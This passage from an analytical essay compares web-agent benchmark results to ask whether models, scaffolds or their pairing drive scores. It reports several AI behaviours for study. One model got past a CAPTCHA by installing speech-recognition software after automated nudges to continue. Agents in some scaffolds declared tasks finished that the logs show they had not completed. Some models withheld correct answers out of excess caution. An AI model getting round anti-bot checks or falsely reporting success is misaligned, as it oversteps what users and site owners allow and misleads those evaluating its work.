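SeeAct is a simple agent from early 2024, and three of the five newer agents did no better. With 300 tasks, each score has a sampling error of almost 3 points, so the first four agents are effectively tied. Three of those four use different scaffolds around the same model, and their scores differ by at most 2.7 points, or eight tasks. This gap is far smaller than AgentOccam's lead over the original WebArena agent, probably because none of the three scaffolds was a minimal baseline.

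The two agents far ahead of the rest both have computer-use models, which are trained to operate software, usually from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Claude Computer Use 3.5 has one too, but it did not beat SeeAct. Training a model for computer use was evidently not enough, and the quality of the resulting model mattered a great deal. Between versions 3.5 and 3.7, Anthropic's agent gained 27 points overall and went from 11 to 24 successes on the 74 hard tasks. Anthropic may also have revised the accompanying tools, so the gain may not come from the model alone, but this pair is closer to a pure change of model than any other in the table.

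Xue and colleagues also looked at what Operator did differently. Most agents typed broad keywords into a site's search box, while Operator made better use of filters. It used Ctrl+F to find text on long pages, and it regularly rechecked the task's requirements and corrected filters it had missed. It also explored more, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on tasks it completed, while the other agents took about as many as a person. Some difficult tasks took Operator up to 44 minutes.

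The rechecking resembles the self-checks that Zhang and colleagues built into their full scaffold. If Operator's model learned to recheck in training, that fits the argument that training replaces scaffold features. But outsiders can't see Operator's instructions, and the long runs were possible only because its scaffold allowed them. Operator's remaining failures seem to come more from the model. Wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7% of its errors, and it often overlooked or misapplied limits on numbers and dates.

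### Training a model in a fixed scaffold

In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the model but kept the scaffold the same. They trained two small open models on web tasks and compared each with its original version on Online-Mind2Web. The scaffold gave the model fixed instructions and a screenshot, and accepted nine commands, including clicking a point, typing and going back. WebJudge-7B, a cheaper version of WebJudge, scored the runs.

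Training raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 29.3% to 38.0%, and that of Qwen3.5-4B from 25.7% to 33.3%. (The paper gives the first gain as 9.3 points, but its scores differ by 8.7.) Each gain is a little more than twice its sampling error, and both models improved by similar amounts, so the improvement is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Tang and colleagues did not adjust the part of the model that processes images, so the gain came from what the language model did with the image.

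To obtain training examples, Tang and colleagues took web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and discarded dead pages and addresses that overlapped with the benchmarks. The model Qwen3-VL-235B looked at each remaining page, wrote three possible tasks and selected the most feasible one. An agent then attempted that task in a live browser, which produced 203,238 runs, each on a different website. The researchers removed runs that ended improperly or that a model judged unsuccessful, which left about 30% of the steps. They sampled 200,000 of those steps, had another model rewrite the reasoning in a uniform style, and trained on the result.

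The agent that produced these examples had a much richer scaffold than the models trained on them. It was an extension of Browser Use, which supplied a list of the page's interactive elements along with the screenshot, kept a running memory and checked whether the task was finished. The trained models did not receive the list. In that sense, training transferred some of the scaffold's work to the model, which is consistent with the argument. But a good scaffold also helped produce the better model.

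Tang and colleagues' ablation suggests that the models learned more than the test's command format. When they trained the 4B model on the raw runs, including failures, it scored 24.0%, slightly below the untrained model. Applying both filters raised the score to 31.0%, and adding the rewritten reasoning raised it to 33.3%. All these versions had plenty of practice with the commands, so the difference must come mostly from the quality of the examples.

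Even after training, the 4B model often got stuck in loops, so a scaffold could still help. In a sample of 100 runs, 29 kept clicking the same point, 22 kept going back and 20 ended in repeated scrolling. A scaffold could detect these loops and tell the model that its last action had no effect. The sample also raises a question about the judge, WebJudge-7B, which counted a third of all runs as successes even though only 11 of the sampled runs ended with a proper finish or a final answer.

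Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, compares four finished models in one scaffold. All four had the same general instructions and access to screenshots and the page's structure, and each score is an average of five runs on WebArena. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 53.1% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 58.5%, Opus 4.5 65.3% and Opus 4.6 68.0%. Going from the smallest model to the best added 15 points, which is more than Hwang and colleagues gained by putting GPT-5 into WebChallenger, but less than either Hwang's or Yang's team gained by replacing a minimal scaffold.

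Specialised training can also outweigh size. On Steel.dev's list of WebArena results, A3-Qwen3.5-9B, a small model trained for web tasks, scores 42.1%, while GPT-4o from May 2024 scores 23.5%. Both ran in BrowserGym, but two years apart and possibly with different settings.

### The best scores today

Published scores have risen far above Operator's 61.3%, but developers now use different scaffolds and judges. The highest score on Online-Mind2Web is 97%, for Browser Use's commercial agent. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller, who runs Browser Use, attributes the largest improvement to the scaffold. Browser Use had the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly propose and test changes to the scaffold. One change let the web agent write Python to read pages and extract data, in addition to clicking and typing. Browser Use also built the judge, itself an agent, and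 adjusted it to agree with human judges.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% on the same benchmark from screenshots alone, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas. Müller points out that OpenAI didn't publish the judge, the scaffold or the results for individual tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* includes a figure of 84% for that model, but it comes from a customer's statement, which eCommerceNews attributes to Miguel Gonzalez of Browserbase, which makes the Stagehand scaffold.

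| Benchmark | Agent | Score (%) | Scaffold | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Browser Use Cloud | 97 | Browser commands and Python | Browser Use's own agent |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | Screenshots only, otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Online-Mind2Web | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | Browserbase's test, no details | Not named |
| WebArena | WebTactix with DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.3 | Search over possible actions, with several roles for the model | Developers' count, without 13 tasks |
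| WebArena | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0 | One model, screenshots and page structure | WebArena's checkers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-4 |
| WebArena-Verified | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | Screenshots and page structure | Not named |

The table's scores can't be used to rank models. Gonzalez describes Opus 4.8's 84% as a clear improvement over GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 must have scored below 84% in Browserbase's test, yet OpenAI reports almost 93% for the older GPT-5.4. The two companies probably used different scaffolds or judges, since OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at using websites.

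WebTactix also counts its successes out of 799 tasks. Out of all 812, its score would be 73.2%. WebArena-Verified is a revised version of WebArena, so GPT-5.4's score there doesn't show that it is slightly worse than Opus 4.6.

The judge alone can change a score by more than most differences between current agents. When Xue and colleagues used WebJudge to score the same Operator runs, they got 71.8% with GPT-4o as the judging model and 58.3% with o4-mini, while human judges gave 61.3%. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, therefore asks developers to use o4-mini and to withhold the agent's own statements from the judge, because these may describe things that never happened. It also keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic judging. Müller argues that a judge given only screenshots cannot follow agents that write code and extract thousands of items. He may well be right,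 but the 97% comes from a new judge, so it can't be compared directly with older scores.

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. According to Steel.dev, the company Yutori tested several computer-use models under identical settings. Human judges scored Claude 4.0 higher than Claude 4.5 (61.0% to 55.0%), while WebJudge scored it lower (47.7% to 59.3%).

For the newest models, developers have partly moved on to other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of general computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Mind2Web it reports speed, with tasks finishing 1.9 times as fast as before. OpenAI attributes that gain to both the model and a scaffold update, so the figure doesn't separate their effects.

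### Computer-use models in their own scaffolds

The main weakness in the case for the model is that developers usually test a computer-use model in a scaffold that provides the same kind of screenshot and the same set of commands the model was trained on. When such an agent beats SeeAct by 30 points, part of the lead may come from the model, part from the scaffold, and part from how well the two fit together.

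Separating the model's share of the lead from the scaffold's would require running Operator's model in SeeAct and GPT-4o in Operator's scaffold. OpenAI's scaffold isn't public, but SeeAct is, and with GPT-5 it scored 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web, according to Princeton HAL's *SeeAct* page. GPT-5 is newer and generally stronger than Operator's model, yet in this older scaffold it scored 19 points below Operator. The two tests may have used different judges, but a gap that large suggests that general ability doesn't explain Operator's lead, and that its special training, its scaffold or the fit between them contributed.

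In one WebArena comparison, a better scaffold made up for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.5% in Anthropic's scaffold. Steel.dev lists 68.0% for the same model in Claude Code with an added tool for finding things on the screen, the same score that the much stronger Opus 4.6 got in Anthropic's scaffold. The tool apparently uses another model to locate the target, so the scaffold's software isn't the only difference. Still, a developer with access only to Sonnet 4.5 could have gained about as much from the new scaffold as from waiting for Opus 4.6.

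*OpAgent* (2026) reports an even larger gain, but it added a scaffold and a far stronger model at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to the scaffold alone. A single trained model completed 38.1% of WebArena's tasks when allowed five attempts at each, while the full system, which divides the work among several specialised roles, completed 71.6%. According to Steel.dev, the full system uses Gemini 3 Pro to plan, reflect on mistakes and summarise, and uses a trained Qwen model only to locate the targets.

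The best evidence against the objection would be computer-use models that rank in the same order in different scaffolds. Steel.dev's figures for Online-Mind2Web allow a small comparison of this kind. In Yutori's tests, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% and Claude 4.5 scored 55.0%. In Stagehand, Gemini scored 65.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.0%. If Yutori also used Sonnet, changing the model changed the average score by 12 points, while changing the scaffold changed it by 2. However, there are only four scores, and the judges may have differed. Both tests also ran the models as computer-use agents, which is what their developers trained them to be, so the results don't show how much of Gemini's lead would remain in a scaffold designed for text.

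## The case that the match between model and scaffold matters most

On a third view, the value of a model or a scaffold depends on what it is paired with, because a scaffold that helps one model can harm another. Good evidence supports the weak form of this view, that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. The strong form, that the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for more of the variation in scores than either main effect, holds for some groups of models but not for others.

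The most useful data on web tasks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models in the same scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. For Online-Mind2Web, HAL ran ten model configurations in each of two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser Use.

### How SeeAct and Browser-Use work

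*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) presents SeeAct, a web agent built around GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that reads images. At each step, GPT-4V first receives a screenshot, the task and a list of its earlier actions, but no HTML, and describes in words what to do next, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A small ranking model then picks out 50 likely elements from the page's HTML, and GPT-4V chooses among them through multiple-choice questions that each list up to 17 elements, with "none" as an option. The agent can click, type or select from a menu.

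SeeAct loses the most accuracy in its second stage. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-4V got 39.1% of the steps right with the multiple-choice method and 61.9% when people identified the element it was referring to. Zheng and colleagues also tried drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot, but accuracy fell to 20.3% because GPT-4V made up labels or attached the right box to the wrong number. A model that read images more accurately might have done well with the boxes, so even the choice of grounding method depended on the model.

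Browser-Use works mainly from the page's structure. It turns the page into a numbered list of interactive elements and can add a screenshot, according to a reference page by VIPS. The model names an element from the list in a single stage. It can click, type, go to a web address, extract content from a page or declare the task done, according to the guide *browser use*.

The two also differ in memory. SeeAct carries forward only the list of earlier actions. In the kettle refund, that list might record a click on "My Account", but it wouldn't contain the order number. Browser-Use can keep the results of earlier commands in the model's input, according to the AI Agent Index's profile of the software, *Browser Use*. If the agent had extracted the order number from the account page, the number could still be in the input when the agent reached the form.

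Because the scaffolds differ in observation, actions and memory, comparing them can show which one a model does better in, but not which feature is responsible. HAL also modified some scaffolds to stop them from failing, so its versions may not match the published designs exactly.

### Ten configurations in two scaffolds

The leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page gives 22 scores. Two belong to DeepSeek models that ran only in Browser-Use, and the other 20 form complete pairs. "High", "medium" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. Scores are success rates in per cent, and differences between them are in percentage points.

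| Model configuration | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | 31.7 | 18.3 | +13.3 | 25.0 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.0 | 20.0 | +12.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5, medium | 42.3 | 32.0 | +10.3 | 37.2 |
| o3, medium | 39.0 | 29.0 | +10.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 | −2.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.7 | 39.3 | −2.7 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | −3.3 | 38.3 |
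| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 | −6.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.3 | 39.3 | −9.0 | 34.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | −10.0 | 33.3 |
| Average | 33.4 | 32.2 | +1.2 | 32.8 |

GPT-5 scores 14 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SeeAct but 6 points lower in Browser-Use. Across all ten configurations, the score in one scaffold barely predicts the score in the other. The correlation is 0.07, where 1 would mean that the scores rise together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. With so few configurations, the true correlation could be a good deal higher, but picking a model for Browser-Use by its SeeAct score would have worked little better than picking at random.

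The same decomposition as for AgentOccam shows how much of the variation this accounts for. The scaffolds average 33.4% and 32.2%, each 0.6 points from the overall average of 32.8%, so the variance due to the scaffold is 0.6 squared, or about 0.4.

The model's main effect for each configuration is its average over the two scaffolds minus the overall average of 32.8. GPT-5 is 4.4 points above the overall average, and o4-mini on its low setting is 7.8 points below. The average of the ten squared differences is 21.5.

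The remaining variation comes from the interaction between model and scaffold. If the two main effects simply added up, GPT-5 in SeeAct would score 32.8 + 4.4 + 0.6 = 37.8%. It scored 42.3%, which is 4.5 points higher, and in Browser-Use it scored 4.5 points lower than predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.3% in SeeAct, 5.6 points below the predicted 33.9%, and in Browser-Use it scored 5.6 points above its prediction. The average of all the squared differences is 18.9.

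The model accounts for 53% of the total variance of 40.7, the scaffold for 1% and the interaction between them for 46%. Switching between SeeAct and Browser-Use changed a configuration's score by 7.9 points on average, but the gains and losses almost cancel out, so the two scaffolds have similar average scores.

These data neither establish nor refute the strong form of the claim. The model's share (53%) is slightly larger than the interaction's (46%), but the gap is too small to rank them. HAL ran each pair only once, and sampling error alone would produce roughly a sixth of the interaction and about a seventh of the model effect.

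Counting the configurations as ten separate models also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini each appear at two reasoning settings. Averaging the two settings leaves seven models, and the shares become 50% for the model, 2% for the scaffold and 48% for the interaction. The result therefore doesn't come from the double entries, but seven models from three companies are still a small sample.

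Bias in the judge could explain the small scaffold effect. Xue and colleagues found that WebJudge, running on o4-mini, scored SeeAct 0.7 points lower than human judges did and Browser Use 4.0 points lower. A similar bias in HAL's scores would be enough to produce SeeAct's 1.2-point lead. It would not produce the interaction between model and scaffold unless the judge also scored some models more harshly than others.

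### Which models did better where

Kapoor and colleagues generalise that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better with SeeAct. They conclude that designing a good agent "requires carefully matching models to scaffolds". But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 6 points higher in Browser-Use than in SeeAct. The configurations that scored at least 10 points lower in Browser-Use all use OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning in itself doesn't explain the loss, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 9 points higher in Browser-Use than in SeeAct.

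One possible explanation is that the software connecting these models to the scaffolds worked badly. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and those scaffolds broke until someone repaired them. HAL's agents also used an older OpenAI programming interface than the one OpenAI now recommends. And if an agent hits a limit on the number of requests and fails silently, the benchmark counts a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues report all of these problems for HAL in general, but do not say that they affected the Browser-Use runs. If they did, part of the 46% reflects easily fixed software faults rather than whether a model works better with a numbered list than a screenshot.

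Results on another benchmark make a serious fault less likely. HAL's *Browser-Use* page also covers AssistantBench, where agents search the open web to answer questions. In the same scaffold, o3 scored 38.8%, GPT-5 35.2%, GPT-4.1 17.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.7%. The OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, led by a wide margin, which would be very unlikely if their connection to the scaffold were broken.

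The models' ranking in Browser-Use on AssistantBench is thus almost the reverse of their ranking on Online-Mind2Web, so a model that suits a scaffold on one kind of task may suit it poorly on another. However, some of the reversal comes from the wording of the tasks. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, obeyed so strictly that they withheld correct answers.

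### WebPageBench

HAL's models date from 2025. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, September 2026) is a newer comparison, with results for 24 pairs of model and scaffold. Its 152 tasks use six mock Russian-language sites, including a marketplace, a hotel search and a rail ticket office.

It needs no judge because each site logs an event whenever the agent does something that counts, such as choosing a city or adding an item to the basket. A task specifies which events must appear in the log and with what values. One task, buying an economy ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg, has seven conditions. An agent that picks the wrong fare meets six of them and scores zero. The log also shows whether an agent that says it has finished actually did the task.

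The table gives verified success in per cent, with the share of tasks that the agent declared finished in brackets.

| Model | OpenManus | Browser-Use | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.2 (100.0) | 71.1 (99.3) | 57.2 (46.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.2 (100.0) | 70.4 (99.3) | 62.5 (63.8) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.1 (97.4) | 78.9 (99.3) | 45.4 (34.2) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.3 (100.0) | 73.7 (100.0) | not run |

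OpenManus is the best scaffold for Gemini and the worst for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose best score, 79.6%, came in a scaffold the researchers built themselves. Comparing OpenManus with Browser-Use is especially informative because the two differ mainly in their prompts. OpenManus here runs on Browser-Use's software and gives the model the same kind of page description. Yet moving from Browser-Use to OpenManus raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Luna's by 11.

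The first three models ran in all three scaffolds. Across their nine scores, the scaffold accounts for 56% of the variance, the model for 6% and the interaction between them for 38%. Most of the scaffold's share comes from OpenHands, a platform built for software development that gives the model only the text of the page. Without OpenHands, Qwen can be included, and the shares for the four models in the other two scaffolds are 53% for the model, 1% for the scaffold and 46% for the interaction. HAL's data gives the same percentages, which must be partly coincidence. The scaffold's share therefore depends heavily on whether one weak scaffold is included, while the interaction is large either way.

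Each score again comes from a single run. The opposite shifts for Gemini and Luna differ by 22 points, which would be about three times the sampling error if the 152 tasks were independent. The tasks aren't fully independent, because 87 of them are copies of others with a changed button, calendar or colour scheme, and an agent that fails the original will often fail the copies too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) illustrates how little a test of this size can settle. It ran four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about banking rules, and one model's compliance ranged from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the scaffold. Even so, the test for an interaction between model and scaffold gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

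The figures in brackets depend mostly on the scaffold. In OpenManus and Browser-Use, every model marked at least 97% of the tasks as finished, regardless of how many it had completed. With OpenManus, Luna marked all 152 tasks as finished but had completed only 59% of them. In OpenHands, it marked 63.8% as finished, close to the 62.5% it had completed according to the log. Gemini under-reported its successes in OpenHands, where 18 of its 87 verified successes ended without being marked as finished. An evaluation based on the agents' own reports would have rated OpenManus as nearly perfect with every model and missed the interaction between model and scaffold.

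### Models of very different strength

The interaction looks large in both datasets partly because the models are fairly close in overall strength. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of models, with five models run in four scaffolds on three benchmarks of computer work, mostly on the command line. On the hardest benchmark, a 63-task version of Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% and GPT-6 Astra 49.2% in the OpenHands scaffold. In a minimal scaffold called PI, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra 60.3%.

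For those two models across the four scaffolds, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 46% of the variance, the model for 42% and the scaffold for 13%. With all five models, the model's share rises to 88% and the interaction's falls to 10%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 10% in every scaffold, so no choice of scaffold could make up for its weakness. Like the Binding Constraint Thesis, the strong form of the claim can therefore be true only where the models are of similar strength.

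Even among similar models, finding that the best scaffold varies by model is only weak evidence that the match matters. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three coding scaffolds. Each scaffold came first with two models, and two scaffolds tied for first with the seventh model. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds scored within 1.5 points of each other. Chance would produce similar results if the scaffolds made no difference. HAL's differences of 10 points or more are much harder to attribute to chance.

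A developer may also find one scaffold that works well enough for every model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of models, yet the scaffold OpenCode came about equally close to the best available result for each of the three models compared. In HAL's data, the ten model configurations average 36.7% when each uses the better of its two scaffolds, compared with 33.4% when all use SeeAct. Matching could therefore add at most 3.3 points on average for someone who runs all ten, and probably adds less, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. But someone who runs only o4-mini, and runs it in Browser-Use, could gain 12 or 13 points by switching to SeeAct.

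### Where a good match could come from

Li and colleagues read the records of individual runs to find out why a scaffold suited one model and not another. In several cases, a model's habit conflicted with a scaffold's default setting. PI puts no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes blocks the whole run. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands and did well there. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 kept issuing an edit command with a required part missing, and OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. That rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them Kimi's, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. Kimi avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, a scaffold with separate commands for writing and editing files, and got its best score there on all three benchmarks.

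These cases show how a mismatch can arise, but Li and colleagues compared only a few runs this closely, and the scaffolds differed in many other settings. Web scaffolds have similar rules. For example, the original WebArena agent's limit on repeated actions would penalise a model that clicks again while a slow page loads more than it would a model that waits. Habits like these might explain HAL's results, but that is conjecture until someone examines those runs in the same way.

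A match that raises the score isn't always one the user would want. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to solve the CAPTCHA. Two of those scaffolds ended the run there, with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, sent the model an automatic message to continue. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, got past it and completed the task.

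Training is a second possible source of a good match. Companies often develop a model and a scaffold together, and the model may learn the scaffold's commands and page format. If so, a model should do best in its maker's own scaffold, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of Li and colleagues' benchmarks and trailed OpenHands by 8 points on the third. OpenAI's Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared a neutral scaffold, Inspect, with scaffolds associated with five model families. Relative to Inspect, DeepSeek's model gained 4.4 points in the DeepSeek scaffold, the GLM model lost 6.8 in its own, and the results for Claude, GPT and Qwen were inconclusive. A model and scaffold from the same company evidently aren't always a good match. The company may have built its scaffold for a product and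 trained its models in several other scaffolds.

Experiments that control the training give clearer results. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and trained models in scaffolds that gave them different amounts of information. The more informative scaffold helped when it was in place during training, but adding it only afterwards recovered little of the benefit. A developer who trains a model in a bare scaffold therefore can't always make up the difference by switching to a better scaffold later.

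*Polar* (2026) describes software for training a model by trial and error inside existing scaffolds without modifying them. Li and colleagues report that the same model gained 22.6 points when it trained in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's own maker. The model's earlier training may have fitted it to Qwen Code but not to Codex. However, a model that starts with a low score also has more room to improve, so the difference in gains doesn't prove this.

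Training can also make a model less dependent on one scaffold. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) systematically varied the scaffold during training, and the resulting models did better in combinations not used in training, including finished scaffolds from other developers. If model makers adopt this widely, the interaction between model and scaffold should shrink, and a ranking of models on one scaffold would better predict their ranking on another.

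On web tasks, the evidence that training matches a model to a scaffold is weaker. In WebPageBench, the general model Qwen3.8-27B scored between 73.7% and 76.3% in scaffolds that described the page's structure, but 48.0% in one that supplied only screenshots. Fara-1.5-9B, a computer-use model a third of its size, scored 63.8% from screenshots. Training that fits a model to a particular kind of input could explain this result, but Emelyanov and colleagues didn't run Fara in the other scaffolds, so Fara may simply be a strong model for its size.

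Browser Use now offers its own model, bu-2-0, for use in its scaffold, so joint development of models and scaffolds is no longer limited to model developers. To test whether joint development creates a match, researchers would need to train one copy of a model in Browser-Use and another in SeeAct, with the same tasks and the same amount of training, and then run both copies in both scaffolds. If each copy did better than the other in the scaffold where it had trained, training would be the cause. Without such a test, it remains a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well in Browser-Use because Anthropic had trained it on something similar.

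## Does it help to show the model less of the page?

Unlike HAL's comparison of SeeAct with Browser-Use, some experiments isolate the effect of the page format by changing nothing else. Most of them test ways of shortening the page, since developers have long assumed that models act better with less to read. Shorter pages do seem to help many weaker models, but several stronger ones complete more tasks when they receive the full HTML.

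Developers originally shortened pages because they didn't fit in the model's input. This was still a problem in *Beyond Pixels* (2025), where 42% of the raw pages tested exceeded GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens. Some newer models accept a million tokens, but the developer has to pay for them. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $2 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1. At that price, 15 steps with WorkArena's average HTML input cost about $1.70, compared with $0.20 for the accessibility tree. Most of the extra text is also irrelevant to the task and may distract the model. *Region4Web* counts an average of 2,473 elements per page on 137 real websites, while a task involves a median of six actions on a page.

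But shortening a page sometimes removes information the model needs. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking page covered by a privacy notice. An agent that read a plain accessibility tree did not recognise that the notice blocked the page, and kept trying to use the form behind it. An agent with screenshots did recognise this, but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. A shortened page may also omit hidden state, such as which menu option is selected or whether a button is disabled. A program that keeps only text related to the user's request might delete a line saying that the refund period for the kettle has ended, because the request never mentioned a refund period.

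### How scaffolds shorten pages

The most common way to shorten a page is to show the model its accessibility tree, which is roughly a tenth as long as the HTML. According to Vardanyan, the tree keeps each element's role, label, description and focus state.

Some scaffolds shorten the page using fixed rules. AgentOccam, for example, merges duplicate lines. The algorithm in *Beyond Pixels* trims the HTML while trying to preserve the elements an agent can act on and the features that distinguish them. The crudest rule is to cut off the bottom of a long page. When Kerboua and colleagues limited the agent's input to 5,000 tokens in this way, GPT-4.1's success rate on WorkArena fell from 53.6% to 44.5%.

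Fixed rules ignore what the user wants. Kerboua and colleagues' own method, FocusAgent, has a cheaper model decide what to keep at each step:

1. The scaffold numbers the lines of the accessibility tree.
2. The cheaper model, such as GPT-4.1-mini, reads the numbered tree and the user's goal, and returns the ranges of lines it considers relevant.
3. The scaffold deletes the other lines and leaves a note of how many it removed.
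4. The main model reads the shortened tree and chooses an action.

The prompt tells the cheaper model to keep a line when in doubt. GPT-4.1 completed 52.6% of 114 WebArena forum tasks with this prompt, but 39.5% with one that asked only for relevant lines.

The table shows percentage success rates on 330 WorkArena tasks and 381 WebArena tasks when GPT-4.1-mini selected the lines. The selection removed between 50% and 63% of the tree.

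| Main model | WorkArena, full tree | WorkArena, selected lines | WebArena, full tree | WebArena, selected lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0 | 33.9 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so GPT-4.1's losses could be due to chance. Claude lost 4 to 5 points on both benchmarks, and Kerboua and colleagues trace most of its failures to selections that left out too much of the page. Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the three models, gained 7 points on WorkArena, or 11 when GPT-5-mini selected the lines. It gained nothing on WebArena.

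Halving the tree cuts the cost by less than half, because the cheaper model that selects the lines still has to read all of it. A full WorkArena run with GPT-4.1 cost $55.60 with the whole tree and $45.10 with GPT-4.1-mini selecting lines, a saving of 19%. With GPT-5-mini, the run cost $38.10 and the success rate was 53.2%, practically the same as with the whole tree. BM25, a standard keyword search, did as well for less, scoring 53.3% at a cost of $34.30 when it retrieved pieces of 400 tokens. Kerboua and colleagues object that keyword search needs tuning, since it scored only 45.8% with pieces of 200 tokens, but their prompt experiment shows that FocusAgent needs tuning too.

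LCoW, the method in *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), uses a separate model to rewrite the page rather than selecting from it. This model copies out the relevant elements and adds explanations, for instance that a group of buttons contains the storage options for a tablet. To train it, Lee and colleagues collect successful runs and have the model write several versions of each page. They then check how many of three agents (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) choose the correct action after reading each version. The model trains on the best version of each page, and the process can be repeated with the improved model.

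On 165 WorkArena tasks, one round of this training raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 44.8% to 55.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 11.5% to 41.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no part in the training, went from 1.2% to 37.0%. The gap between the best and worst of five models shrank from 44 points to 19.

These gains are large, but shorter text explains only some of them. Lee and colleagues trained the rewriting model on the same 33 types of task they tested it on, and it learned to write whatever leads an agent to the right action. In one of their examples, the rewritten page includes advice to go to the next page of a list. A weak agent that follows such advice is partly relying on the decisions of a second, trained model. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages for itself without any training, it completed only 7.3% of the tasks. Lee and colleagues also report that the rewriting model did not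 generalize to a broad range of tasks with unfamiliar page elements, and that rewriting slows the agent down.

In both methods, a model has to read the whole page before anyone can shorten it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prune4Web*, avoid this by having the model describe what to look for without seeing the HTML. The model first looks at a screenshot and writes a small sub-task, such as entering the order number. From the sub-task it produces keywords with weights, which complete a scoring program. The program goes through the interactive elements of the page, and each keyword match adds this to an element's score:

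keyword weight × quality of the match × importance of the matching text

An exact match counts for more than a partial one, and visible text counts for more than a hidden attribute. Suppose the keyword "order number" has a weight of 40, and an exact match in visible text multiplies it by 1. The box labelled "Order number" then scores 40, a link called "Order tracking" might score 12 for a loose match, and the "Submit" button scores 0. The scaffold keeps the 20 highest-scoring elements, and the model chooses among them.

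On saved pages, with the correct sub-task supplied, a trained model with 3 billion parameters picked the right element 88.3% of the time, up from 46.8% with the unpruned HTML. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did equally well, so writing keywords is evidently easy. There is much less evidence from live websites. Using the scoring program instead of letting a model select the elements directly raised GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 26.3% to 31.6% and left GPT-4o's unchanged at 42.1%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention 30 live tasks, but these percentages fit 19 tasks better, in which case GPT-4o-mini completed only one more task.

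### HTML against the accessibility tree

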